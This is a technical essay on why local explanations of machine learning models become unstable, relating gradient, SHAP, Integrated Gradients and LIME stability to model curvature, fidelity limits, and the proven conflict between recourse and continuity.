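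The experiment shows that close neighbours with nearly equal outputs can have almost unrelated explanations. It does not show how often this happens to ordinary neighbours, because the researchers looked for the most damaging changes and all four networks are old. Dombrowski and colleagues call curvature "one important culprit". Their best evidence is that the original explanations largely reappeared when they computed them with a smaller β, a form of smoothing. Their theorem covers only the normalised gradient, and they expected similar results for the methods that pass scores backwards but had not proved any.

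### Explanations built from differences in output

A model's gradient can be small everywhere and still change abruptly between nearby inputs. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two features whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), while at (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). Someone who saw only the first gradient would conclude that the second feature is irrelevant, yet raising that feature from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Comparing outputs at inputs farther apart would have revealed the second feature's effect and given much the same explanation at both points.

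SHAP works with such comparisons, since each SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. Let G be the model's steepest slope. When the input moves a distance s, each output changes by at most Gs, and the difference between two outputs by at most 2Gs. The weights add up to 1, so each SHAP value also changes by at most 2Gs. For all d features together,

‖SHAP(x′) − SHAP(x)‖ ≤ 2√d G ‖x′ − x‖

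A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes, so its stability between nearby inputs depends on how fast that rate changes, which the second derivative measures. SHAP values are differences in output, so a limit on the model's slope is enough to keep them from changing abruptly, with no limit on the second derivative needed.

Khan and colleagues prove a version that allows exceptions, because few complex models have a useful slope limit that holds everywhere. They call a model probabilistically Lipschitz if, for at least a share 1 − α of pairs of similar inputs drawn from the data, its output changes by at most G times the distance between the inputs. The limit on SHAP values then also holds for a guaranteed share of pairs, but this share can be smaller than 1 − α because SHAP removes features by replacing their values, with zero in this proof, and the model's slope has to be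 limited at the altered inputs too. For example, a bank has no records of applicants aged zero, so it can't use its records to measure how steep the model is there.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. The limit is 20G times the distance with 100 features, and 776G times the distance with the 150,528 values of a colour photograph. Khan and colleagues compared their guarantees with measured stability for three methods and four classifiers on each of seven datasets. They found that the measurements met the guarantee in every case, often by a wide margin, and concluded that a tighter one should be possible.

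They prove the same limit for methods that remove one feature at a time, such as occlusion. For RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random maskings that leave the feature visible, the limit is half as large, because each score uses one output rather than the difference between two. Yet RISE was consistently less stable than SHAP in their experiments, so a lower theoretical limit does not necessarily make a method more stable in practice. RISE may have been less stable because a general rise in the output raises every RISE score but cancels out in SHAP's subtraction.

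These guarantees can fail for LIME when it sorts feature values into bins, such as incomes from $50,000 to $60,000, which is an option in its version for tabular data. Khan and colleagues point out that two inputs in the same bins receive the same explanation, while two on either side of a boundary can receive completely different ones, however close they are and however smooth the model is. The method, rather than the model, causes this change. Khan and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that without bins, LIME's stability depends on the model's steepest slope, as SmoothGrad's does.

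### Stable SHAP values require a stable model

The dependence also runs the other way, since SHAP values add up to the output minus a constant. Günther and colleagues put a number on it. Suppose that within some region around an input, the SHAP value of each feature j stays within ε_j of its value at that input. The output then stays within

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_d

of its value there. If a model has ten features and none of their SHAP values moves by more than 0.01, the score cannot move by more than 0.1. Conversely, if the score differs by 0.2 between two similar applicants, at least one SHAP value must differ by 0.02 or more.

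Providers of explanations seldom guarantee that a model is stable in this sense, so users cannot assume that its SHAP values are stable. Günther and colleagues give an example from a model that predicts heart disease. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP values for age were positive for some and negative for others, even when the patients were almost the same age. These neighbours may still differ in ways that matter, but a doctor who saw only one of the values would have a poor idea of how the model treats age.

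A stable gradient does not imply a stable output. The function 100x has the same gradient everywhere, but its output and its SHAP value both change by 1 when x changes by 0.01. For Yeh and colleagues' function, the gradient is the unstable explanation, because the two inputs have nearly the same output but different slopes. Neither method is more stable in general, because steepness affects SHAP values and curvature affects gradients.

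SHAP values can also change when the output is stable, because the changes for different features can cancel. The two inputs in the softplus example have equal outputs, but the SHAP value of x₁ falls by exactly 0.05 from one to the other, and that of x₂ rises by 0.05. These changes are the same for every β, whereas the change in the gradient is about 40 times larger when β is 100 than when it is 1.

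### Integrated Gradients depends on both

Integrated Gradients averages slopes but, like SHAP, divides up a difference in output. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit for models with a single layer, f(x) = A(w·x), where w is a vector of weights and A is a smooth function. With u now standing for the baseline, the explanation changes by at most

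( max|A′| ‖w‖ + ½ max|A″| ‖w‖² ‖x − u‖ ) ‖x′ − x‖

For such a model, max|A′| ‖w‖ is the steepest slope G, and max|A″| ‖w‖² is the largest curvature K. The limit is therefore G plus half of K times the distance to the baseline, all multiplied by the distance between the inputs.

The two parts correspond to two effects of moving x. First, the distance from the baseline to x changes, and Integrated Gradients multiplies this distance by the average slope, which is at most G. Second, the path from the baseline to x shifts. Its start stays fixed and its end moves the full distance between the inputs, so its points move half that distance on average, and the average gradient changes by at most K times half that distance. The same argument gives this limit for any model with second derivatives, regardless of the number of layers.

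Bhusal and colleagues describe the dependence on the distance to the baseline, ‖x − u‖, as benign. This distance can be in the hundreds for a large image, but a slightly more careful calculation supports their description. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's gradient by that feature's difference from the baseline, so we can replace ‖x − u‖ with the largest distance in any single feature. For pixels between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, that distance is at most 1.

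Even so, Integrated Gradients attributions can jump at a kink. Suppose a score equals income x₁ minus debt x₂, or zero if debt is larger. This is a single-layer model with a ReLU. The table compares two nearly identical applicants, using a baseline of zero for both features.

| | Income 1, debt 0.99 | Income 0.99, debt 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.01 | 0 |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, −0.99) | (0, 0) |
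| SHAP | (0.505, −0.495) | (0.495, −0.495) |

The kink runs along the line where income equals debt. The straight paths from the baseline to the two applicants stay on opposite sides of it, so averaging along each path doesn't make the two explanations more similar. SHAP also evaluates the model with only one of the features present, far from the kink, where the two applicants look almost alike.

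### High curvature permits instability but does not prove it

All these results are upper limits on how much the gradient can change. If the curvature is low, the gradient must be stable, but high curvature at an input does not mean that the gradient will change much between that input and a given neighbour.

An explanation can change less between nearby inputs than the curvature allows, partly because curvature measures the fastest change over all directions and most neighbours lie in other directions. If a model with two features has the output (h/2)x₁², changing x₂ leaves the gradient unchanged, however large h is. The effect is stronger with many features. If all the curvature of a model for colour photographs lay in one direction, a random step would typically have only about 1/388 of its length in that direction. This may be why random noise changed the maps in Ghorbani and colleagues'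 experiments much less than perturbations designed to change them.

The gradient can also change and then return to its earlier value between two inputs. For example, the function sin(kx)/k has slopes between −1 and 1 and curvature as high as k, but its slopes are identical at inputs 2π/k apart. The difference between two gradients is the sum of the changes along the line between the inputs, and the bound ignores any cancellation among those changes.

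Limits calculated from a network's weights are looser still. In Dombrowski and colleagues' proof, β is multiplied by a sum of products of the weight matrices' norms. For ten layers whose matrices each have norm 2, that sum is about 2.1 million. The theorem explains why a smaller β should make explanations more stable, but its limit is too loose for deciding whether a particular explanation is reliable.

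If the gradient of a smooth model changes by 1.4 over a distance of 0.14, the curvature must reach at least 10 somewhere between the two inputs. A high local Lipschitz ratio for an exactly computed gradient therefore proves that the model bends sharply nearby. The same ratio for LIME proves nothing about the model, because sampling noise or the edge of a bin could have produced it.

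## When the explanation is too simple for a curved model

An explanation of a highly curved model has to change between similar inputs only if it must match the model to within some set error. Without that requirement, a bank could send every applicant the same letter, however curved its model is. For the parabola f(x) = (h/2)x², we can calculate how small the error must be before the explanation has to change.

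### One line for two inputs

Suppose that the explanation at an input x₀ is a straight line, and that it has to describe the model at every input within a distance r of x₀. The tolerance is the largest mismatch in output that the reader will accept anywhere in this region. At a nearby input x₀ + t, the model's output is

f(x₀ + t) = (h/2)x₀² + hx₀t + (h/2)t²

A line with slope hx₀ can match the first two terms exactly. The third term is 0 at the centre of the region and hr²/2 at both ends, so the line does best if it runs halfway between these values. Its largest error is then

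hr²/4

and occurs at the centre and at both ends. Tilting the line in either direction makes the largest error worse. At a tolerance of exactly hr²/4 the slope therefore has to be hx₀, and at any lower tolerance no line will do. The tangent at x₀ has the same slope but twice the error, hr²/2, because it has to agree with the model at x₀ itself.

Now take a second input a distance D away, with D no more than 2r. If both inputs are to have the same slope, the best choice is halfway between the two correct slopes. The largest error around each input is then

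h(r + D/2)²/4

This is also the error of the best single line over both regions together, since they form one interval of radius r + D/2.

With h = 10 and r = D = 0.1, the two errors are 0.025 and 0.05625. At a tolerance τ between them, the slope has to change by at least h(D + 2r) − 4√(hτ) from one input to the other:

| Tolerance | Smallest possible change in slope |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | No line is accurate enough |
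| 0.025 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 0.04 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.05625 | 0 |

Below a certain tolerance, a faithful straight-line explanation must change between the two inputs. At a tolerance of 0.025, the slope must change by exactly hD = 1, as much as the gradient does. Using a different method cannot prevent this if readers take its attributions as slopes, but lowering the curvature can, because both errors are proportional to h. If h were 1, the two inputs could share a slope with an error of only 0.0056.

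Models with many features have a similar minimum error. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define it as the smallest root-mean-square mismatch that any member of an explanation class can achieve over a region. Neither more samples nor better fitting can reduce it. They argue that if the Hessian H at the input is not zero, the mismatch of any straight-line explanation over a small enough region is at least

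c r² ‖H‖

for some positive constant c. They state this result informally, but it is easy to check for the parabola, where c is about 0.149 if the inputs spread evenly over the region.

Keeping the explanation stable requires accepting more error, describing a smaller region, or using something more expressive than a straight line.

### Accepting more error

For the inputs −0.05 and 0.05, the shared slope is zero, with an error of 0.056. A reader would conclude that the feature makes no difference near either input, yet within 0.1 of the first, the model's output ranges from 0 to 0.1125. A bank could not treat errors of this size as negligible, because the applicant with a score of 0.46 missed a loan by only 0.04.

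A low average error can hide a much larger error near the input being explained. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided. Around each one, Burger fitted a logistic model, whose boundary between the classes is a straight line. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the input. Compared with always guessing the network's average probability, the logistic model removed 74% of the error overall but only 26% close to the input. With the random noise Burger used, only about 4% of the sampled points fall that close, so errors there hardly affect the overall average.

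The part of the model that a simple explanation misses may also be the part that matters most. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear substitutes to whole neural networks and compared their predictions with real outcomes. Some substitutes matched the network closely but lost the accuracy that set it apart from simpler models. In several cases they predicted the outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A bank that used such a substitute to explain its network would describe most of what the network does, but not why the bank prefers it to a simple formula.

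### Describing a smaller region

In the example with h = 10, halving r from 0.1 to 0.05 lets the two inputs share a slope at a tolerance of 0.025. But this is partly because the model's output varies less in a smaller region, which makes any explanation easier to fit. Rao (2025) points out in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that if the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, a constant is accurate to within δ at distances up to δ/L from the input. For a model whose steepest slope is 2, a tolerance of 0.025 gives a radius of 0.0125. Within that radius, "the score is about 0.46" is a faithful and stable explanation, but it mentions no features.

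The gradient avoids this by becoming more exact as the region shrinks, but it describes the model at only one point. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) defines a measure of fidelity called the "explanation gap", which is the squared difference between the model's gradient and the gradient of the simpler model that an explanation implies. The raw gradient implies no simpler model, so its gap is always zero, however curved the model is. A gap of zero therefore doesn't indicate how far from the input a reader can apply the explanation.

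Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, require only that increasing a feature raises the output if its score is positive and lowers it if its score is negative, which is a weaker condition than an accurate slope. Their example is an anomaly detector with one feature, x. It applies the logistic function to x², so its output rises as x moves away from zero in either direction. At x = −0.5 the score should be negative, because raising x keeps the output below its starting value until x reaches 0.5. At x = −0.01 this holds only until 0.01. The closer the input is to the turning point, the smaller the region in which even the sign of the explanation is right. The correct sign is negative just below zero and positive just above it, so the only score that is never wrong on either side is zero, which gives the reader no direction.

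Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, measured how quickly the explanation's error grows with the size of the region. The table shows their results for a neural network that classifies wines from 13 features. They drew random points around each input, with a width that set how far they spread, and calculated the root-mean-square difference between the explanation's probabilities and the network's. The piecewise-linear explanation is a line that can bend at points chosen to fit the model.

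| Width of the region | Error of a straight line | Error of a piecewise-linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.3 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1.0 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

As the width increased from 0.1 to 0.5, the straight line's error grew about 20-fold, close to the 25-fold growth that the r² formula predicts. Beyond 0.5, the error grew more slowly, partly because probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The formula was less accurate for the same kind of network on a diabetes dataset, where the error only doubled between widths of 0.1 and 0.5, from 0.015 to 0.031. These regions may have been too large for the formula, which applies to regions small enough that the curvature hardly varies within them.

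LIME's default width for 13 features is 2.7, which Shrestha and colleagues say is too large to count as local. A user who keeps the default may therefore get a stable explanation that is badly wrong. But a much smaller width causes a different problem when there are many features.

### Regions that contain almost no data

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study a model whose data lie on three spheres with the same centre. The middle sphere has a radius of 1, another is slightly smaller and the third slightly larger, and each holds a third of the data. The model returns −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two. An explanation consists of a ball that contains the input and a linear classifier, which divides the ball with a flat boundary. Two numbers describe its quality:

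- The **local loss** is the share of the data in the ball on which the linear classifier and the model disagree.
- The **local mass** is the share of all the data that lies in the ball.

Under their Theorem 5.1, every explanation of this form for an input on the outer sphere in d dimensions has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d).

A loss of 1/6 is poor, because an explanation that always outputs +1 would be wrong for only a third of the whole dataset. The alternative is harmless with two features, since the region can still contain a third of the data. With 10 features it can contain at most one input in 19,683, and with 30 features at most one in about 69 trillion.

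The reason is partly the same as for the parabola. If a flat boundary touches the middle sphere just below the input, the outer sphere curves down through it at a sideways distance of about √(2β), where β is the gap to the outer sphere. Farther out, points of both classes lie on the same side of the boundary. The gap acts as the tolerance and limits how far a flat explanation can reach.

On a sphere in many dimensions, nearly all points lie almost at right angles to any given point, as seen from the centre. A ball around that point that stops well short of them therefore contains almost none of the sphere, even if it looks large in a two-dimensional drawing.

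In this theorem, curvature means the curvature of the spheres on which the data lie, not the size of the Hessian. The model returns only two values, so its slope doesn't describe it usefully. The spheres also separate the two classes, so their curvature plays much the same role as the curvature of the surfaces of equal output that Dombrowski and colleagues studied. Each sphere has a radius close to 1, so its curvature is not extreme. The region shrinks so quickly because of the number of features.

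An explanation with a tiny local mass can be perfectly accurate, but it describes hardly anyone except the person who receives it, and it is almost impossible for an outsider to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of decisions and explanations an auditor needs is roughly inversely proportional to the smallest local mass. If each region held one applicant in 19,683, borrowers would have to pool tens of thousands of letters before they could expect to find one other person to whom a given letter applied.

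The three spheres are an artificial example, and a different dataset could be much easier to explain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think explanations of photographs have the same problem, because a heat map fits one picture so closely that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on another. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### More expressive explanations

For the parabola, an explanation that gives the formula (h/2)x² can be the same at every input and have no error. An explanation that lists the slope and curvature at each input changes, because the slope is hx₀ at x₀ and h(x₀ + D) at x₀ + D.

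For other smooth models, the natural quadratic explanation adds the Hessian to the tangent:

f(x₀ + u) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·u + ½ u·H(x₀)u

The quadratic explanation's accuracy and stability depend on how fast the Hessian changes, which the third derivatives measure. If K is again the largest curvature in the region, the tangent's error is at most Kr²/2. If T is the largest rate at which the Hessian changes, the quadratic's error is at most Tr³/6. To compare stability, we can use the explanations of two inputs a distance D apart to predict the output at a third input, no more than s from either. The two tangents' predictions differ by at most KsD, and the two quadratics' by at most Ts²D/2.

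The quadratic is the better choice only if the third derivatives are small enough. For the function sin(kx)/k, K is k and T is k², so the quadratic has a smaller upper limit on its error than the tangent only when r is less than 3/k, which is just under half a wavelength. Over a larger region, neither a line nor a parabola approximates a rapidly oscillating model well. For a ReLU network, the calculated Hessian is almost always zero, so the formula for the quadratic reduces to the tangent. A quadratic can still help there, but only if the method fits it to the network's outputs.

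A quadratic explanation also gives the reader more to take in, because a model with d features has d(d + 1)/2 distinct second derivatives. For a colour photograph with 150,528 input values, that is about 11.3 billion numbers.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) limit a linear explanation to a small number of features, citing psychological research that people can keep track of only four or five interacting variables at once. This limit makes the explanation easier to read, but it may raise the smallest achievable error and can never lower it. The best short explanation is also hard to find. Koriche and colleagues look for one under which inputs with the same explained value get nearly the same output from the model. They prove that this task is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in a class believed to extend well beyond NP. A good short explanation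 may therefore exist even if no practical method can guarantee finding it.

One compromise is to use second derivatives in the calculation without showing them all to the reader. Talaei, Oztekin and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Informed Local Explanations (CILE)*, add Hessian information to gradient-based explanations. They report more consistent results than existing methods, with no loss of fidelity. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), it adds up the absolute values of the second derivatives that involve that token, and combines this total with two other measures of importance. The reader still gets one score per token, but the total does not show which other tokens the effect depends on, or whether they strengthen or weaken it. Whenever a method reports one number per feature and readers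 treat it as a slope, the limit for straight lines still applies, however the method calculated the number.

Piecewise-linear explanations add flexibility more gradually. In the wine example, they roughly halved the straight line's error at widths of 0.3 and 1.0, and cut it by almost two-thirds at 0.5. Across all the datasets, models and widths that Shrestha and colleagues tested, the average reduction was 32%. They consider these explanations about as easy to interpret as linear ones, but did not test this with readers.

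Decision trees approximate a curve in steps. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos estimate that a tree's error shrinks at least as fast as 2^(−m/k), where m is the tree's depth and k is the number of dimensions in which the local data effectively vary. For a neural decision tree, which replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual transition, the estimate is 2^(−2m/k). If k is 4, adding four levels halves the estimate for an ordinary tree and quarters it for a neural one, but also multiplies the maximum number of endpoints by 16.

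Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also tested these explanations on neural networks trained on eight tabular datasets. Neural decision trees matched the network better than linear substitutes on seven of the eight. To measure stability, they compared each input's importance scores with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data, where a similarity of 1 means that the scores are proportional. Of those seven datasets, the trees were also more stable on four and less stable on three. On a diabetes dataset, the share of the network's variation that the explanation captured rose from 0.89 to 0.92, and the similarity between neighbours rose from 0.96 to 0.98. On Californian house prices, the share captured rose from 0.30 to 0.96, but the similarity fell from 0.83 to 0.79.

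A more expressive explanation can improve both fidelity and stability, but it doesn't always. On the house prices, the linear explanation was slightly more stable but missed most of what the network did. A richer substitute would also have to change its importance scores wherever the network's slopes changed. Even a perfect quadratic substitute for the parabola has a different slope at every input. If the method reports only that slope, it leaves out the curvature, which is the only part of the explanation that stays the same.

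### What complexity theory proves

Two papers set limits on short explanations of every kind, not just lines, trees and quadratics. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. This measure does not depend on whether the explanation is a formula, a list of rules or a paragraph of text.

Rao proves that an explanation whose Kolmogorov complexity is clearly lower than the model's must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

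The theorem rules out a short explanation that is right about everything. It does not show that a short explanation must be wrong often or by much, and it does not cover stability.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the AI system to the comparison. Suppose that the system gives probability Q(y|x) to an output y for an input x, and that someone writes an explanation e from which a computer can calculate the system's output probabilities for x to any desired precision. Their Theorem 1 is

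−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

- −log Q(y|x) is the logarithm of the system's perplexity, which is low when the system gives y a high probability.
- |e| is the length of the explanation in characters, and L is the largest number of bits needed for a character.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.
- c is a constant that does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

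The idea behind it is data compression. Anyone who knows the exact probabilities can encode y in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and this code together are enough to reconstruct y from x, so they cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Suppose the correct answer to a question takes at least 10,000 bits to produce, and the system gives it a probability of 2^(−1000). Leaving the constant aside, a completely faithful explanation then needs about 9,000 bits, or about 1,300 characters of plain English.

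Suzuki and Wang average this inequality over the situations the system operates in. They conclude that a system cannot both perform well in a complex environment and have short, completely faithful explanations. They recommend that regulators assume explanations will always be incomplete.

Their result barely limits the bank's explanations. A loan decision is a single yes or no, so its complexity is never more than a small constant, and the inequality permits a very short explanation. The result matters most for long outputs, such as text and images. It also applies only to completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits on approximate ones to future work. The calculation for the parabola does concern approximate explanations.

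### Errors on inputs that never occur

Rao distinguishes the worst-case error, over all possible inputs, from the expected error, over the inputs likely to occur in practice. By the theorem about short explanations, a short explanation must differ from the model on some input, but perhaps only on inputs that never occur in practice. Suppose a bank's model follows a simple formula for all adults but behaves erratically for negative ages. The simple formula explains every real decision perfectly, even though no short explanation can reproduce the model on all possible inputs.

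Many explanation methods generate such inputs themselves. Burger added random noise to five numerical features from an American census dataset, including age, working hours, and capital gains and losses. About 73% of the resulting records were physically impossible. Most people in the dataset have no capital gains or losses, so the noise makes at least one of the two negative about three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between the features did not change this figure. If an explanation is fitted or tested on these records, its score could understate or overstate its accuracy for real people.

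The straight-line limit also depends on which inputs count. Suppose a model's output is (h/2)(x₁ − x₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are two records of the same income. The curvature is 2h, so when h is large, no straight line can follow the model closely over a whole region. But if the two records always agree, real inputs never vary in the direction in which the model curves. The output is then zero for every real applicant, and one constant explanation is faithful to all of them. For the original parabola, however, if real inputs fill the interval, the best line's largest errors fall on real cases, including the input that the line is supposed to explain.

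## Proofs that stability conflicts with other requirements

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some models, any attribution method that tells people how to get a better result must sometimes jump, giving opposite advice to two people with nearly identical inputs. A faithful straight-line explanation of a parabola also has to change from one input to the next, but it can change gradually.

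### Explanations as advice

People have recourse if they can change their input enough to get a result they want. Whether they do depends on three things:

- The **reach** δ is the greatest distance by which a person can change the input. Further constraints can rule out some changes, such as becoming younger.
- The **utility** u(x, y) is what the person gains by changing the input from x to y.
- The **threshold** τ is the smallest utility that would satisfy the person.

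The applicant who scored 0.46 and needs 0.50 could have the utility f(y) − f(x) and a threshold of 0.04. An attribution E is recourse sensitive if, at every input x from which the person can reach some satisfactory input,

E(x) = α(y − x), for some α > 0 and some satisfactory y within reach.

The attribution is then an arrow that points from x towards a change that would help. This requirement is lenient because the arrow can have any length above zero and can point to any of several good options. If the person has no options, the attribution can be anything. The step from x to the nearest counterfactual always meets the requirement when used as the attribution.

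### The theorem and its proof for a parabola

Theorem 3 of Fokkema and colleagues states that for any reach above zero and any threshold, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. It has four conditions:

- The utility depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
- There is some output that leaves a person unsatisfied, and some other output that would satisfy that person.
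- The input space contains a straight segment longer than δ, along which people can move freely.
- People can change everything, or at most a fixed number of features, or can move only in certain directions.

Continuity is a very weak form of stability. It requires the change in the explanation to shrink to zero as the change in the input does, but it does not limit how fast the explanation can change. Where an explanation is discontinuous, its local Lipschitz ratio is infinite.

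The idea of the proof is easiest to see for f(x) = x², when people want to raise the output by at least τ = 1 and have a reach of δ = 2. A full step to the left raises the output by

(x − 2)² − x² = 4 − 4x

which is at least 1 when x ≤ 0.75. Shorter steps to the left never do better where a full one fails. Let L be the set of inputs from which moving left can help, and R the set from which moving right can help. Then L contains every x up to 0.75 and, by symmetry, R contains every x from −0.75 upwards. They overlap on [−0.75, 0.75].

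The attribution must be negative to the left of the overlap, where only a move to the left helps, and positive to the right of it, where only a move to the right helps. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous attribution must then equal zero somewhere in the overlap. But a person at that point does have recourse, and an attribution of zero doesn't indicate which way to move. So no continuous attribution can give a direction to everyone who has recourse.

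Such a jump may barely register in max-sensitivity, because the arrows can have any length. A method could give −0.001 for inputs below zero and 0.001 for all others, and neighbouring inputs on either side of zero would still get opposite advice.

### How much curvature the conflict needs

Fokkema and colleagues use only x², whose curvature is 2, but the same calculation for f(x) = (h/2)x² brings out the role of curvature. A full step to the left now raises the output by (h/2)(δ² − 2δx), so L contains every x up to

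b = δ/2 − τ/(hδ)

and R contains every x from −b upwards. The two sets meet when b is at least zero, so the conflict arises exactly when

h ≥ 2τ/δ²

For a threshold of 1 and a reach of 2, the critical curvature is 0.5.

| Curvature h | Moving left can help | Moving right can help | Near the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | x ≤ −1 | x ≥ 1 | No recourse between −1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | x ≤ 0 | x ≥ 0 | Both directions help at 0 |
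| 2 | x ≤ 0.75 | x ≥ −0.75 | Both directions help from −0.75 to 0.75 |
| 200 | x ≤ 0.9975 | x ≥ −0.9975 | Both directions help from −0.9975 to 0.9975 |

Below the critical curvature, the gradient hx is both continuous and recourse sensitive. It is zero at the minimum, but nobody there can gain enough by moving, so recourse sensitivity doesn't require a nonzero gradient at that point.

The same limit applies to any smooth model with one feature when people want to raise its output by τ. Moving at most δ against the gradient can raise the output by no more than hδ²/2, where h is now the model's largest curvature. If that is less than τ, every move of at most δ that raises the output by τ goes in the direction of the gradient.

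How much curvature it takes to cause the conflict depends on how far people can change their inputs. If they can change them ten times as much, a hundredth of the curvature is enough. A model that looks almost flat over the small distances used to measure stability could therefore still cause the conflict for people who can change their income a great deal.

High curvature does not always cause the conflict. The function −(h/2)x² has a single peak, and people on either side should walk towards it, which is where the gradient points. Those close to the peak have nothing worthwhile to gain, so there is no conflict however large h is. In a valley, the best advice leads away from the middle in both directions, and someone in the middle could follow either.

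The model also need not curve at the inputs whose explanations conflict. In their general proof, Fokkema and colleagues use a function that is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. With a reach of 2, it is flat between −1.5 and 1.5 and reaches the better output at −1.75 and 1.75. People near zero can get the better output by moving in either direction, although the model's gradient and curvature are both zero there.

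### Where existing methods fail

If a method is continuous for every model, it must fail to give recourse for some of them. SmoothGrad is always continuous, and for x² it returns 2x. Recourse sensitivity depends on an attribution's direction and not its size, so by that definition SmoothGrad fails only at x = 0, where it returns zero although a step in either direction would raise the output. In practice the failure is wider, because readers may ignore a small attribution. At x = 0.01 the attribution is only 0.02, though a step of 2 to the right would raise the output by 4.04.

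Integrated Gradients can fail over a much larger region. Fokkema and colleagues consider the model e^(−x²) with a baseline of zero, and suppose that people want to reduce the output by some factor. The attribution is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. Someone at x = 3 with a reach of 2 should move right, away from the peak, but the negative attribution points left. The same happens to everyone whose distance to the right of zero is greater than their reach.

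The attribution is correct as a comparison with the baseline, because at x = 3 the feature has lowered the output. It fails only if people read it as advice. The theorem is about explanations that people use to decide what to change, so it does not show that an engineer who wants to know what drove a prediction has to choose between stability and a correct answer.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested several methods on a classifier that accepts or rejects profile pictures based on contrast, the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. Its score is the square of the contrast, a parabola, and it accepts pictures that score at least 5,961, which requires a difference of about 77 on a 255-point scale. In one rejected picture, the person and the background were about equally bright, so making the background either lighter or darker could have got it accepted.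 The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and one version of LIME gave every pixel zero. SHAP gave every pixel almost the same tiny negative value, and another version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive value. Brightening or darkening the whole picture equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of the explanations showed how to get the picture accepted.

### Counterfactuals that jump

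Counterfactual explanations always give recourse when there is any, so they cannot always be continuous. Suppose a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The nearest counterfactual lies straight outwards from the input, so the inputs (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) have the counterfactuals (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The inputs are 0.02 apart and their counterfactuals are 2 apart, a ratio of 100, and the ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach the centre from opposite sides. At the centre, every point on the circle is equally near, and no choice among them makes the explanation continuous.

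Whether some other attribution could do better depends on the reach. Fokkema and colleagues show that for this circle, no attribution is both continuous and recourse-sensitive if the reach is at least 1 but less than 2. Everyone inside can then get out, but people near the edge can't do so by crossing the centre. A multidimensional version of the intermediate value theorem implies that any continuous set of arrows under these conditions is zero somewhere inside the circle.

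If the reach is less than 1, people near the centre cannot get out, so the arrows there can shrink to zero without harming anyone. If it is 2 or more, everyone can get out in any direction, so the same direction works for everyone. That direction is perfectly stable but can be very inefficient. Someone at (−0.99, 0) who is told to go right has to move 1.99, though the left edge is only 0.01 away.

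### When both requirements can hold

The conflict disappears if the target set (the inputs that the model accepts) is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted inputs never leaves the set. Fokkema and colleagues show in Theorem 5 that, if the model is also continuous and people can change every feature, the step to the nearest accepted input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. Convexity ensures that there is only one nearest accepted input, so nobody is midway between two equally good options.

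Convexity guarantees more than continuity, because the points in a convex set nearest to two inputs are never farther apart than the inputs themselves. The counterfactual's local Lipschitz ratio is therefore at most 1. *ElliCE* (2026) uses this to prove the stability of counterfactuals that must remain valid for a set of nearly equally good models. The models' scores are weighted sums of the features, so the inputs that every model in the set accepts form a convex set.

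The guarantee depends on which way the boundary bends, not how sharply. If a model accepts only the inputs inside a circle, the counterfactuals of two rejected applicants are never farther apart than the applicants themselves, however small the circle is. This holds even at a radius of 0.01, where the boundary has a curvature of 100.

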